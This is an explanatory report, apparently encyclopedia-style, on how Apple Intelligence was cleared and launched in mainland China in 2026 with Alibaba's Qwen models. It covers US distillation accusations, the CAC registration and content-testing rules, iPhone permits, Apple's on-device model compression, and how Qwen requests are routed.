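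The agencies alleged that the six companies had done so since 2024, with millions of requests to American models, and that distillation was the core of their strategy, "not merely a supplement" (quoted in CyberScoop). The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the agencies also listed which models each company had targeted and how it had disguised its requests. The White House's April memo on the subject, covered in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), was less specific. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser who wrote the memo, thought that models built this way might not keep up as American companies got better at detecting the practice.

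The agencies' accusation is awkward for Apple, which uses OpenAI's chatbot in other countries. OpenAI had complained earlier in 2026 about distillation by Chinese companies. If the agencies are right about Alibaba, Apple is giving a prominent place to a model that owes some of its ability to American competitors. No public official is known to have made this connection publicly. Bloomberg's *US Says Alibaba, DeepSeek Have ‘Systematically’ Siphoned AI Models* (2026) reports that the agencies addressed their warning to American developers and told them to protect their work. An advisory doesn't prohibit anyone from doing business with the companies it accuses.

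### The law and the reaction after 31 October

As of early December 2026, no publicly known US law or order specifically restricts the partnership. The administration discussed a broader blacklist in 2025 that could have restricted it, but there is no public sign that the administration has imposed one on Alibaba. General export controls still apply to advanced chips and other sensitive technology.

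Congress has focused more on Chinese models used inside the United States. In April 2026 Moolenaar's China committee, formally the Select Committee on the CCP, and the House Homeland Security Committee opened a joint investigation with letters to the American companies Airbnb and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor. According to the select committee, Airbnb had said it relied on Qwen for customer service because it was "fast and cheap".

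In July, the two chairmen conceded in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026) that companies had practical reasons to choose Chinese models, including low cost and easy customization. Nearly 200 American startups sent a letter asking the government not to restrict such models. People's Daily Online presented the letter as a vote of confidence in China's AI industry in *Why Chinese open-source AI models are indispensable to U.S. tech players* (2026), although the startups' stated concern was their own access to open models.

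The committees published their findings on 20 November, three weeks after Apple and Alibaba announced the Qwen integration. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) lists Airbnb, Anysphere and DoorDash, but not Apple, as the businesses that supplied documents and briefings. In *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, Smalley (2026) reports that the 12 recommendations include keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. Neither measure would obviously affect a service for iPhone users in China, and Congress would first have to make them law.

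In August The Next Web wrote in *Apple trained its own AI model for China* that the project was unlikely to escape the kind of scrutiny that Apple's interest in Chinese memory chips had drawn. Yet by early December no official or member of Congress was known to have commented publicly on the 31 October announcement. On 18 November, however, the Select Committee on the CCP (2026) published Moolenaar's objection to another deal, Microsoft selling AI to ByteDance. That deal would give a Chinese company American technology, whereas Apple is offering people in China a Chinese model they could already use.

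## How Chinese regulators cleared the service, July to October 2026

Two Chinese authorities had to act before Apple could switch on Apple Intelligence in mainland China. The CAC had to register the AI service, which it did on 8 July 2026. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which licenses phones for use on China's networks, then had to update the permits of the iPhones that would carry the service. It did so for the newest iPhones on 29 September, but Apple's other devices were further behind.

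### How registration works

The company that offers a service has to register it, whoever trained the model behind it. Besides the security assessment, Article 17 of the Interim Measures requires the company to file details of its algorithm, as the lawyers 解 and 赵 explain in *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (2023). The process usually runs like this:

1. The company tests its own model and writes a self-assessment report.
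2. It files with the cyberspace office of its province or municipality. The file normally contains an application form, the report, the user agreement, the rules for the people who label training data, a list of blocked keywords and the test questions.
3. The local office checks the papers and tries out the service, often through an account that the applicant supplies. It can send the file back for changes.
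4. The local office passes the file to the CAC in Beijing, which makes the final decision together with other government departments.
5. The regulator gives the service a registration number and publishes its name, the company that filed and the date.

The regulator doesn't publish test scores, the size or origin of the model, or the reasons for a delay. Outsiders can therefore see that Apple passed, but not how well or after how many attempts.

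Companies that only connect their product to a model someone else has already registered can skip the national review and record the product with the local office instead. By the end of June 2025, the CAC had registered 439 services, and local offices had recorded another 233 products of this kind, according to MLex's *China registers 439 generative AI services under interim rules, says Internet regulator* (2025). The CAC official probably had this procedure in mind in 2024 when he told the Financial Times that approval would be simple for foreign companies using a vetted Chinese model.

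The national total was 346 three months earlier, according to Xinhua's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025). The CAC was therefore registering about one service a day while Apple's application was reportedly pending, so a general backlog is a poor explanation for Apple's wait.

Apple already knew what could happen to AI services that lacked Chinese licences. 解 and 赵 write that in July 2023 a leading app store operator removed nearly 100 apps offering ChatGPT services in China, telling their developers they lacked the necessary licences. News reports at the time identified the operator as Apple.

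### The content tests

The tests come from GB/T 45654-2025, a national standard that took effect on 1 November 2025. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) contains the full text in English. The "T" marks it as a recommended standard, but regulators use it to judge applications, so a company that wants to register has little choice but to follow it. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei Cloud and OPPO helped to draft the standard, but Apple did not.

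The standard lists 31 kinds of risky content. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", including incitement to subvert the state, separatism, harm to the national image, pornography, and "false and harmful information". Nine concern discrimination, and twelve concern business misconduct or harm to other people's rights. The last two apply to specialized services such as medical advice, where a wrong or useless answer can be dangerous.

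The applicant has to build three banks of questions and test the model on a random sample from each:

| Test | Size of question bank | Size of sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of answers | At least 2,000 | At least 1,000 checked by people, and at least 1,000 by software | At least 90% of answers free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model must refuse | At least 500 | At least 300 | At least 95% refused |
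| Questions the model must not refuse | At least 500 | At least 300 | At most 5% refused |

The main question bank must have at least 50 questions for each of the 17 risks under the headings of politics and discrimination, and at least 20 for each of the other risks. The applicant must update all three banks every month.

The limit on refusals keeps a model from passing by declining every question. A refusal contains no risky content, so such a model would score 100 percent on the first two tests. The third bank prevents this by including questions on subjects that a nervous developer might block altogether. It has to cover China's political system, beliefs, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender, age, occupation and health.

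Suppose a company tests its model on the minimum samples. Reviewers find a listed risk in 70 of 1,000 answers, so the model scores 93 percent, and the software check gives a similar result. The model also refuses 288 of the 300 questions it must refuse, or 96 percent. But it refuses 24 of the 300 questions it ought to answer, or 8 percent. The limit is 15 refusals, so the model fails despite doing well on the other tests. The developer must get it to answer at least nine more of those questions while still refusing at least 285 in the other set. This is hard because the two sets can cover the same subjects and differ mainly in how the questions are worded.

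The safety test's 90 percent requirement applies to "model-generated content", which the standard defines as the model's original output before any further processing. On a plain reading, an applicant whose foreign model fails the test can't add a filter and count only the filtered answers. The applicant has to change the model itself or start with one that its developer has already changed.

The training data must also meet requirements. A company may not use a source if more than 5 percent of a sample from it is illegal or "unhealthy". Reviewers then check at least 4,000 items of each type of data by hand, and 96 percent must be clean. Foreign data is allowed, but the company must combine it "reasonably" with Chinese data. A developer that had trained a model on the worldwide web without these rules in mind could struggle to produce the records afterwards.

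It is unclear how strictly officials apply these requirements. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which published the translation, doubts in *Cybersecurity Technology* that the stricter measures can be enforced, because competition among Chinese AI companies is fierce. One weakness of the tests is that the applicant writes the questions, and the standard suggests using a bank of risky test questions to improve the model before testing it again. A good score on familiar questions doesn't show how the model handles new ones, so the local office's own trial of the service matters more.

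The standard took effect while Apple's application was reportedly pending. This probably changed little, because the standard had the same pass marks as the technical document it replaced, TC260-003 of February 2024.

### The list of 15 July

Apple applied through a subsidiary, Apple Technology Development (Shanghai). The CAC announced the registration a week after completing it, in a notice about seven generative AI services "on the device side" of mobile phones. 网易数码's *国家网信办发布端侧生成式人工智能服务备案公告* (2026) gives the notice's full title.

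The seven were Apple Intelligence, Samsung's Galaxy AI, Huawei's Xiaoyi, OPPO's AndesGPT, and services from Xiaomi, vivo and Nubia. Caixin's *China Clears Mobile AI Models, Paving Way for Apple Intelligence* (2026) identifies the companies, and TechNode's *Alibaba's Qwen to be integrated into Apple Intelligence* (2026) names the Huawei and OPPO models. Some Chinese reports list ZTE instead of Nubia, ZTE's phone brand.

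Caixin describes this as the first time the CAC had cleared models made specifically for smartphones, though Huawei and other Chinese phone makers had already offered AI features for years. 林 (2026), in *苹果“Apple智能”大模型完成国内备案 接入千问和AI能力*, contrasts Apple's delay with Huawei, Xiaomi and OPPO, whose on-device models had all completed registration in 2026. This common comparison looks unfair because Apple, though far behind those companies in products, was on the same list of approvals.

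On-device models run on the phone itself, which creates a problem for regulators. A company can correct a cloud model for everyone at once, but an on-device model can keep answering without a connection, and the phone's owner may not update it for months. *端侧大模型安全风险与治理研究* (2025), a study from the state research institute 赛迪研究院, describes speed and privacy as benefits of such models but warns that they bring new security problems.

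The national standard has extra rules for models that run on the phone. The user must activate the service through an official channel. The phone needs a security module that checks the model's output against a keyword list, keeps logs and fetches new keywords when the phone is online. The company must also send security patches and repeatedly remind users who haven't installed a major model update.

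Apple's entry covered only Apple phones, and it is unclear whether that includes features that run on servers. Outside China, Apple runs some features, such as summaries in Writing Tools, on its own servers, and it has announced summaries for China too. They may run entirely on the phone there, or Apple may have permission for a server model that the July notice doesn't mention. 极果's *国行Apple智能来了！能用哪些功能，哪些手机可升级，一文看懂* (2026) points out that Apple hasn't explained how it divides the work between phone and cloud in China.

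### The permits of 29 September

Every phone model on sale in mainland China needs a network access permit from MIIT. On 29 September the ministry replaced the permits for the folding iPhone Duo (model A3721) and the iPhone 18 Pro (A3718), and the new versions carry the registration numbers of three AI models:

- **Apple 智能:** Shanghai-AppleZhiNeng-202506160057
- **Tongyi Wanxiang**, Alibaba's image model: Shanghai-TongYiWanXiang-202410090024
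- **Qwen:** ZheJiang-TongYiQianWen-20230901

These details come from 金融界's *苹果iPhone Duo国行版完成换证，新增Apple智能、通义万象、通义千问大模型备案编号* (2026), an automatically generated news brief based on the ministry's licence records. According to the brief, the change also covers the iPhone 15 Pro, the 15 Pro Max and later models. The South China Morning Post also reported permits for Qwen and Tongyi Wanxiang on the Duo, the 18 Pro and earlier iPhones, according to ChinaTechNews' *Apple Intelligence Coming to China in December With iOS 27.3* (2026).

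Alibaba's models already had their registration numbers, Qwen since 2023 and Tongyi Wanxiang since 2024. In September 2026 they were added to the permits of particular iPhones. There is no public sign that the ministry tested their answers again. When the news came out on 14 October, many reports presented it as approval of Alibaba's technology. *Alibaba AI models cleared for use in Apple Intelligence in China* (Tate, 2026) is a typical headline.

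The next day, Tim Cook said in Shanghai that Apple Intelligence had approval for China, according to China Daily's *Apple Intelligence approved for China, Cook says in Shanghai* (2026). His statement matches the public records for the iPhone.

A model on the permit won't necessarily appear in the first release. Tongyi Wanxiang generates images, but ChinaTechNews cited a Bloomberg report that iOS 27.3 would not include Image Playground, Apple's image generator. Apple may plan to use the model later or in a smaller feature.

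None of the three registration numbers covers Baidu, although unnamed sources had said for more than a year that it would supply part of the service. 林 reported in July that Baidu was still working on search and Siri. If the list of numbers is complete, the simplest explanation is that Baidu provides search results, which don't need a separate generative AI registration. Apple could also have postponed or dropped Baidu's part, and the permits don't show which explanation is right.

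### Why the models have separate numbers

Apple has its own registration, under its own subsidiary. If it had only put its name on Qwen, it could have used Alibaba's registration and had its product recorded locally. The separate registration is the best official evidence that Apple Intelligence in China is more than Qwen with an Apple interface. 极果 concludes that Apple's model and Alibaba's exist side by side, at least for compliance purposes.

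Separate registrations also make Apple's Shanghai company responsible to the regulator for what "Apple 智能" produces, and Alibaba responsible for Qwen. Presumably Alibaba can replace its model without reopening Apple's registration, and a problem with Qwen's registration wouldn't automatically stop Apple from offering proofreading or notification summaries.

The registration numbers don't identify who trained Apple's model. A company can adapt another developer's open-weight model and register the result as its own service, so the registration would look the same if Apple had started from a downloaded version of Qwen. Reuters' report that Apple trained the model with Alibaba's support must be based on other evidence.

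Apple's number also contains what looks like a date, 16 June 2025, almost 13 months before the registration. The regulator hasn't explained it, but it may be the day officials accepted the file. If so, the review of that file took 387 days, and the application that Apple and Alibaba had reportedly submitted by February 2025 was either an earlier version or had not yet formally entered the system. This would fit the Financial Times' report that Apple and Alibaba submitted several products during 2025.

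Alibaba released its Qwen3 models for MLX on the same day, 16 June 2025. The shared date may be a coincidence, but it makes AppleInsider's reading of that release slightly more plausible.

Apple still has to deal with the regulator after registration. Bloomberg reported that Apple must let the Chinese government approve updates to the models, according to ChinaTechNews. The national standard only requires a company to repeat its own safety assessment after an important update, but officials may ask for more in practice. If they do, Chinese users could get new versions of the model later than users elsewhere.

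### iPad, Mac and Vision Pro

According to MacRumors, Alibaba told Reuters in July that Qwen would power features on iPhones, iPads, Macs and the Vision Pro headset. But Apple's announcement on 31 October listed features only for the iPhone, and Apple said other platforms would follow once it had the necessary approvals.

One of those approvals came nine days later, on 9 November, when the Shanghai cyberspace office announced that the registration of "Apple 智能" also covered Apple's tablets and laptops, according to 第一财经's *Apple智能”生成式人工智能服务新增苹果平板、笔记本电脑两类场景，已完成备案* (2026). The office treated them as two new "scenarios" for the existing service, so registration evidently depends on the type of device as well as the model. 凤凰网科技's *Apple智能新增平板和笔记本场景备案，国行覆盖范围扩大* (2026) calls the extension a regulatory basis for bringing the features to iPads and MacBooks later.

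English-language headlines slightly overstated the scope of the registration. AppleInsider's *Apple Intelligence gets registered for iPad, Mac use in China* (2026) refers to the Mac in general, but the Shanghai notice covers only laptops, not the iMac, Mac mini and Mac Studio, which run the same operating system as a MacBook. Unless Apple obtains another extension or the office interprets "laptop" broadly, Apple may have to switch the features off on its desktop computers in China.

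The position in mid-November 2026 was as follows:

| Device | CAC registration | MIIT permit with model numbers | Release date |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 15 Pro and later supported iPhones | Yes, 8 July | Yes, reported in October | December, with iOS 27.3 |
| iPad | Yes, announced 9 November | None reported | None announced |
| MacBook | Yes, announced 9 November | None reported | None announced |
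| iMac, Mac mini, Mac Studio | Not named in either notice | None reported | None announced |
| Vision Pro | Not named in either notice | None reported | None announced |

The gaps in the permit column mean different things for different devices. An iPad with a mobile connection needs a network access permit much as a phone does, so Apple may have to update that permit before launch. A MacBook connects over Wi-Fi and may not need one. Of the devices on Alibaba's July list, the Vision Pro is the furthest from release because neither the July nor the November notice covers headsets.

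## The model Apple trained for China

The July registration made Apple responsible for an AI service in China but didn't show who had trained the model behind it. On 14 August 2026, Reuters reported that Apple had trained a large language model specifically for the Chinese market. Three unnamed people familiar with the matter said Apple had developed the model in partnership with Alibaba and trained it with Alibaba's support, according to AsiaOne's copy of the story. Neither company responded to Reuters' questions, and neither is known to have described the model since.

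Reuters called this a departure from Apple's strategy of relying on other companies' models in China. But Apple had reportedly already considered using its own models there in 2024, when regulators seemed unlikely to approve them.

Reuters also wrote that Apple would be the first foreign company with Beijing's approval to offer a proprietary AI model in China. MacRumors' *Apple Trained Own AI Model for China Market With Help From Alibaba* repeated this as fact. But Samsung's Galaxy AI was on the same list of registrations, so the claim is true only if Samsung's service relies on another company's model.

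The story did not give the model's size, say whether the model ran on phones or servers, or identify the weights (parameters) from which Apple began training. Reuters also said it was unclear how the model would work with Qwen. MacRumors compared Qwen's role to ChatGPT's outside China, which would leave the built-in features to Apple's model.

The CAC registered Apple's service as on-device, so the model in the Reuters story is probably the one that runs on the phone. If so, Apple's published work on its other on-device models is the best available guide to how it works.

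### How Apple fits a model into a phone

Apple's standard on-device model has about 3 billion weights, which the phone has to keep in working memory while it writes an answer. The phone has little memory to spare. *Punching Above Their Weight* (2026), a paper on very small language models, explains that the operating system, the apps and the model's temporary data share this memory. Apple Intelligence needs at least 8 GB of memory, according to *iOS 27 and iPadOS 27 don't drop support for any iPhones* (2026), and the iPhone 15 Pro is among the oldest iPhones with that much.

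At 16 bits each, 3 billion weights take up 6 GB, which would leave an iPhone 15 Pro only 2 GB for everything else. Apple therefore compresses the model to about 2 bits per weight:

3 billion weights × 2 bits = 6 billion bits = 0.75 GB

The model's full memory use is somewhat higher. Apple keeps the embedding table, which turns pieces of text into numbers, at 4 bits per weight, according to *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models*. The phone also needs room for an image-reading component of about 300 million parameters and for a cache of intermediate results that grows with the length of the text. Apple made the cache 37.5 percent smaller by having the model's later layers reuse what the earlier ones stored.

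Two bits can represent only four values. Apple's engineers got the smoothest training with −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, which they multiply by a scale that the model learns for each group of weights. If the scale is 0.02, the available values are −0.03, −0.01, 0.01 and 0.03. A weight of 0.013 becomes 0.01, and one of 0.024 becomes 0.03.

Rounding a finished model this coarsely would do a lot of damage, so Apple simulates the rounding during training and the model adjusts to it. The model still loses some quality. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the on-device model scored 67.8 before Apple's optimizations and 64.4 after. On IFEval, which tests how well a model follows instructions, its score fell from 85.1 to 82.3. Apple's server model, compressed to about 3.6 bits per weight, lost less than a point on MMLU.

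Apple improves such a small model by using adapters, which are extra weights that specialize it for a particular feature. Apple freezes the main model and trains only the adapter. The adapter is small because it stores its changes to a layer as two thin tables of numbers, which the phone multiplies together. Suppose a layer has 2,048 × 2,048 weights, or about 4.2 million. A rank-32 adapter, the kind that Apple's toolkit for app developers produces, needs one table of 2,048 × 32 and another of 32 × 2,048, for a total of about 131,000 numbers, or 3 percent of the original layer.

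Apple tells developers that each adapter works with only one version of the main model. If the same is true of Apple's own adapters, a separate Chinese model would require Apple to train a second adapter for every feature, and to retrain them all whenever that model changes. App developers who train adapters would also need a version for the Chinese model.

Apple could have avoided much of this work by keeping its international model and adding Chinese adapters. The hardware would not have prevented this, since some mainland iPhones downloaded models, apparently the international ones, during the accidental activation that City News Service reported in March 2026.

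Chinese rules on training data may help explain why Apple went further. An adapter can change a model's answers but not the data the main model was trained on, which the national standard also limits. Apple's web crawler has collected text from hundreds of billions of pages around the world. Showing Chinese officials that this material met their standard could have been harder than training a separate model on data Apple had chosen for the purpose.

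### The 2026 generation

In June 2026 Apple announced its third generation of Apple Foundation Models (AFM 3), which it had "custom-built in collaboration with Google". Three of the five models run on servers and two run on Apple's devices. The smaller on-device model, AFM 3 Core, again has 3 billion parameters. In a comparison with the 2025 model, Apple's graders preferred AFM 3 Core's text answers on 45.6 percent of prompts and the older model's on 23.3 percent.

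The larger one, AFM 3 Core Advanced, has 20 billion parameters. At 2 bits each, they would take up 5 GB, although Apple has published that level of compression only for its previous generation of models. The phone keeps the full model in flash storage, alongside photos and apps, and uses only 1 to 4 billion parameters at a time.

Core Advanced is a variation on a common design that divides much of a model into "experts", groups of weights that it uses only for some inputs. On a server, such a model usually picks experts again for each token (a word or word fragment). A phone can't move data from flash storage into memory quickly enough to do that, so Core Advanced picks its experts after processing the whole request, loads any that aren't already in memory, and changes the selection only occasionally. A large group of shared experts stays active throughout.

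Apple varies the number of active parameters by task. For dictation and for Siri's more expressive voices, it tested the model with 1 billion active. Graders preferred the new dictation 44.7 percent of the time and the old version 17.6 percent.

Core Advanced needs a phone with 12 GB of memory, according to MacRumors' *Which iPhones Support Every iOS 27 Feature?* (2026). The active weights alone don't explain this, since 4 billion of them would take up only 1 GB at 2 bits each. Apple may store them at a higher precision, or it may want enough free memory to switch experts without closing other apps.

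| Model | Parameters | iPhones on sale before the iPhone 18 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| AFM 3 Core | 3 billion, all active | 15 Pro, 15 Pro Max, all iPhone 16 models, 17, 17e |
| AFM 3 Core Advanced | 20 billion, 1 to 4 billion active | 17 Pro, 17 Pro Max, iPhone Air |

MacRumors does not name the model that the phones in the first row use, but AFM 3 Core is the only other on-device model in the family. The analyst Ming-Chi Kuo expected the iPhone 18 Pro, 18 Pro Max and Duo to have 12 GB, which would put them in the second row.

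### What the supported iPhones imply

The Chinese test version of November 2026 works on the iPhone 15 Pro and 15 Pro Max, the iPhone 16 series and later iPhones, according to 中华网's *国行版苹果智能更新上线 需预留7GB存储空间* (2026). The oldest supported phones are the same as elsewhere. Apple hasn't said which AI model the phones run in China, so any conclusion about that model is an inference.

The first Chinese features probably don't need anything as demanding as Core Advanced, because they run on phones with 8 GB. A larger model may come later. In August, 凤凰网's *iOS 27代码确认* (2026) reported that a more powerful on-device model would be limited to phones with 12 GB and was still awaiting review. However, its account of Apple's plans may not be reliable, because it also suggested that the Chinese features might arrive with the first release of iOS 27, and they did not.

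The Chinese model's generation is harder to determine. The first release leaves out Siri AI and the other new features that Apple presented in June 2026, according to 凤凰网's *iOS 27.3测试版上线，国行iPhone可体验苹果智能* (2026), so Apple could run it on a model of the 2025 type. Apple's registration number also suggests a 2025 model, because it appears to contain the date 16 June 2025, almost a year before Apple announced AFM 3. But Apple could have replaced the model while the application was pending, and AFM 3 Core would fit on the same phones.

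The list doesn't show that the model has 3 billion parameters either, because Alibaba's 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, at 4 bits per weight, could also run on an iPhone 15 Pro.

The size of the download doesn't settle the matter either. According to 中华网, the test version requires up to 7 GB of data, more than nine times the size of 3 billion weights at 2 bits each. The download presumably also contains adapters and separate models for images and translation. The phone has to store all of this, but doesn't have to load it all into memory at once.

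A much larger model can fit on an iPhone if a developer compresses it enough. In July 2026 PrismML, a company that grew out of research at the California Institute of Technology, released compressed versions of a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters. TNW's *Alibaba stock jumps 4% after Qwen is approved to run Apple Intelligence* reports that PrismML said it had reduced the model from roughly 54 GB to under 4 GB, small enough for an iPhone 15 or newer. That is less than 1.2 bits per weight, compared with Apple's 2.

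There is no public evidence that Apple will ship PrismML's model in China, although TNW covered the model's release in the same article as Apple's registration and added that Apple was reportedly in talks with the company. PrismML worked from weights that anyone can download, and the standard iPhone 15, on which it said the model could run, doesn't support Apple Intelligence. Even if the model fits into memory, the phone has to read several times as much data as it does with Apple's small model if the larger one uses all its weights for every token, which takes more time and battery power.

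### What Alibaba could have contributed

Reuters' sources said only that Alibaba supported the training. Apple's technical reports show where a partner could be useful, and 凤凰网's *国行iPhone用上AI不远了，揭秘苹果如何打造“中国特供”模型* (2026) suggests that Alibaba may have helped with Chinese text, computing, safety tuning, evaluation or synthetic data. The evidence for these possibilities varies, and all of it is indirect.

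Safety tuning, which means training the model to give answers that Chinese rules allow and to refuse questions that they require it to refuse, has the best circumstantial support. Alibaba had registered Qwen in 2023 and later helped draft the national standard. *iOS 27代码确认* also reports that, according to a privacy notice in an August test version of iOS 27, a local partner supplied the safety mechanism for the Chinese service and its components could update automatically. But the notice apparently describes a content filter that works separately from the model, and the article's account of it doesn't name Alibaba. Alibaba could have supplied the filter without helping tune the model.

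The main evidence about Chinese training data comes from a source who told The Information in February 2025 that Alibaba's consumer records could help to train models, as AppleInsider recounted. Li (2025) added that other Chinese models had disappointed Apple because they were poor at understanding what users wanted and accounting for how they used their phones. Shopping data may therefore have been part of the training, but the source was explaining why Apple chose Alibaba, 18 months before Reuters reported on the model.

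Apple says it doesn't train its models on its users' private data or on their interactions with its products. That promise doesn't clearly cover records Alibaba holds on its own customers, and Apple also uses data it licenses or buys. Still, ordinary Chinese text would probably have been more useful to Apple than purchase histories. A model that proofreads emails has to handle Chinese well, and the national standard requires companies that use foreign data to combine it with Chinese data.

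There is no specific evidence that Alibaba supplied computing power, though it could easily have done so through its cloud business. Apple has rented such capacity before, training its 2025 server model on 8,192 of Google's AI chips and using Google's chips again for AFM 3. A 3-billion-parameter model would need far less capacity than a leading chatbot, so Apple wouldn't have depended on Alibaba for computing power.

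Alibaba could also have helped with evaluation. When Apple adds a language, it has native speakers write test prompts, asks graders whether the answers sound natural to local users, and hires people to provoke harmful answers. Apple had already tested its 2025 models in Simplified Chinese, so it could judge how good the model's Chinese was without Alibaba. Alibaba's experience would have been more useful for the official content tests.

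The last possibility is synthetic data, meaning training examples that another model writes. For example, Apple could have trained its small model on Chinese summaries written by a large Qwen model. This is a form of distillation, the technique at the centre of the American complaints against Alibaba, but it is uncontroversial when the larger model's owner agrees to it. Apple already uses synthetic data to train its other models, but nobody has reported that it used Qwen's output for this one.

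Apple and Alibaba probably began working together well before the Reuters story. According to Business Recorder, they had jointly developed the features they had reportedly submitted to the CAC by February 2025. It is unclear from the wording whether they had already developed a model together or had only connected Apple's features to Qwen.

### Why "Apple's own model" need not mean one trained from scratch

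A company that trains a model from scratch starts with random weights and adjusts them over trillions of tokens of text. It can also start from a model that already works and continue training it on new material. Reuters' description fits either approach, so the Chinese model could have begun in at least three ways:

- Apple could have started with random weights and a new collection of data. This is the most expensive option, but it is affordable at 3 billion parameters and would make the origin of the data easiest to document for the CAC.
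- Apple could have continued training one of its existing models on more Chinese material. This would preserve a design that already suits its chips, along with whatever problems the original data posed under Chinese rules.
- Apple could have started from one of Qwen's open-weight models. Such a model would already be strong in Chinese, and Alibaba knew how it had been trained. Apple would then have had to adapt it to its own compression methods and train new adapters.

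Apple's tests show why the third option might have appealed to it. In 2025 Apple compared its on-device model, before compression, with two small Qwen models on benchmarks including MMMLU, a multilingual version of MMLU, and MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems in several languages.

| Test | Apple's on-device model (about 3 billion parameters) | Qwen-2.5-3B | Qwen-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 67.85 | 66.37 | 75.10 |
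| MMMLU | 60.60 | 56.53 | 66.52 |
| MGSM | 74.91 | 64.80 | 82.97 |

Apple's model beat the Qwen model closest to it in size but lost clearly to the newer Qwen model, which is about a third larger. These scores aren't specific to Chinese and don't measure speed or battery use. They suggest that Qwen would have been a reasonable starting point, but they don't suggest that Apple needed it.

Apple calls the AFM 3 models its own, but it had outside help with them. According to 凤凰网's analysis of the Chinese model, Apple decided on AFM 3's design, training process and privacy protections, while Google supplied model technology and computing. The analysis considers a similar arrangement with Alibaba very likely, which is plausible but a guess based on Apple's work with a different partner. The article acknowledges that Reuters did not say where the Chinese model's starting weights came from or whether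 it was based on Qwen.

Whether Apple started from Qwen's weights would matter even to people who leave the Qwen integration switched off. If it did, their built-in features would still use a model derived from Alibaba's, which might share some of Qwen's tendencies and gaps in knowledge. That alone wouldn't send their requests to Alibaba, because running a model on the phone doesn't require contacting the company that first trained it. After the public release, researchers may be able to settle the question by comparing the model files on a Chinese iPhone with Qwen's open weights, if they can read those files.

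## What Qwen does on a Chinese iPhone: the October announcement and the test versions

Apple and Alibaba published the details of the Qwen integration on 31 October 2026, Apple on its Chinese newsroom site and Alibaba in a statement. It was still 30 October in California, so American reports often date the news and the test version that followed a day earlier than Chinese reports do.

The features work on the iPhone 15 Pro and 15 Pro Max, the iPhone 16 and later models, the iPhone Air and the iPhone Duo, according to China Daily's *Qwen-powered Apple AI to launch in China in December* (2026). Owners must set both the phone and Siri to Simplified Chinese or English.

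Alibaba's statement, as Xinhua relayed it, offers Qwen to people who bought a supported iPhone in China and to people whose device location and Apple Account region are both set to China. The Chinese technology site ifanr (爱范儿) gives almost the same rules for the Chinese version as a whole in *刚刚，国行 Apple 智能官宣，但满血 SiriAI 还得等* (2026), but adds people in mainland China who haven't signed in to any Apple Account. Under these rules, an iPhone bought in Shanghai gets the Chinese version whichever account its owner uses. An iPhone bought in New York gets it in Shanghai if the owner has a Chinese account, but not if the owner is a visitor with an American one.

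Eddie Wu of Alibaba said Qwen would be "deeply integrated into experiences across the Apple ecosystem". But as 极果 pointed out, Apple said that Qwen was joining only some Apple Intelligence experiences, and that Apple's own models power Apple Intelligence as a whole.

The feature list supports Apple's version, because most of it doesn't mention Qwen. According to 凤凰网科技, the first release includes:

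- Live Translation in Messages, FaceTime and phone calls, and for face-to-face conversations through some AirPods
- rewriting, proofreading and summarizing in Writing Tools
- Clean Up, which removes unwanted objects from photos, and photo search in everyday language
- Genmoji, which makes a custom emoji from a description
- summaries of emails, notifications, voice notes and phone calls, along with suggested replies
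- a version of Siri that accepts typed requests and copes better with muddled sentences

### Three ways to reach Qwen

Apple had already described the link to Qwen, apparently too early. On 8 August, Reuters reporter Eduardo Baptista wrote about a Chinese guide on Apple's support site for connecting Qwen to Siri and Writing Tools on a Mac. The guide was online only briefly, according to MacRumors' *Apple Briefly Posts China Guide for Connecting Siri to Qwen AI* (2026). The setup required macOS 26.6 and a Qwen account, and there was no equivalent guide for the iPhone. By October, Apple was prioritizing the iPhone, and the Mac version had no release date. Apple had also added the option to sign in with an Apple Account.

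Siri can draw on Qwen's broader knowledge for some requests. Users can also ask about a photo or a document, including PDFs and presentations. Apple says users will see a permission request before a question, document or image goes to Qwen. They must also sign in, which Siri doesn't require for ChatGPT.

**Compose with Qwen** (千问创作 in Chinese), an option in Writing Tools, produces new text or images from a prompt. Apple's own tools only work on existing text. DoNews' *一文看清楚* (2026) gives the example of an employee asking Qwen for a tactful way to tell a manager that this month's target is impossible.

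The ability to make images probably explains why the iPhone permits include Tongyi Wanxiang, although Alibaba could be using a different image model.

In mid-October Bloomberg had reported that the text generation tools would be limited in China, according to ChinaTechNews. The announcement contains no obvious limit of this kind. Bloomberg may have meant that Apple's tools edit text while Qwen drafts it, but Apple divided the work with ChatGPT in the same way in 2024.

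To ask Qwen about something in front of them, users open Visual Intelligence by holding the camera button, or from the Action button or Control Center, and point the phone at it. The screen shows "Ask", "Translate" and "Search", and "Ask" sends the picture to Qwen with a question. DoNews suggests pointing the camera at an English menu and asking which dishes would suit someone who doesn't eat seafood.

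### One request from start to finish

Suppose a tenant has a rental contract as a PDF and wants to know how much notice to give. 爱范儿's *实测 iPhone 国行 AI* (2026) describes a hands-on test of the first developer version. The site tried a text question, not a PDF, but its account and Apple's description together show roughly what the tenant would see:

1. The tenant opens the contract and asks Siri, either aloud or by double-tapping the bottom of the screen and typing.
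2. Siri handles simple questions and phone settings itself. A question about the contents of a document is one of the requests that Apple assigns to Qwen.
3. A message asks for permission to send the question and the document. When 爱范儿 refused permission for its own question, Siri dropped the request without offering another answer.
4. If the tenant hasn't signed in yet, the phone asks for a Qwen account or an Apple Account. Signing in with Apple allows the tenant to hide their email address from Alibaba.
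5. The request goes to Alibaba's cloud, where a Qwen model reads it and writes an answer.
6. The answer appears in Siri. 爱范儿 waited 7 or 8 seconds for its text question, and a long contract could take longer. If the tenant signed in with a Qwen account, the request also shows up in the history of the Qwen app.

The tenant can tell from the permission message that the contract is about to be sent from the phone to another company's servers. 极果 advises people to watch for this message when handling medical records, contracts or private chats.

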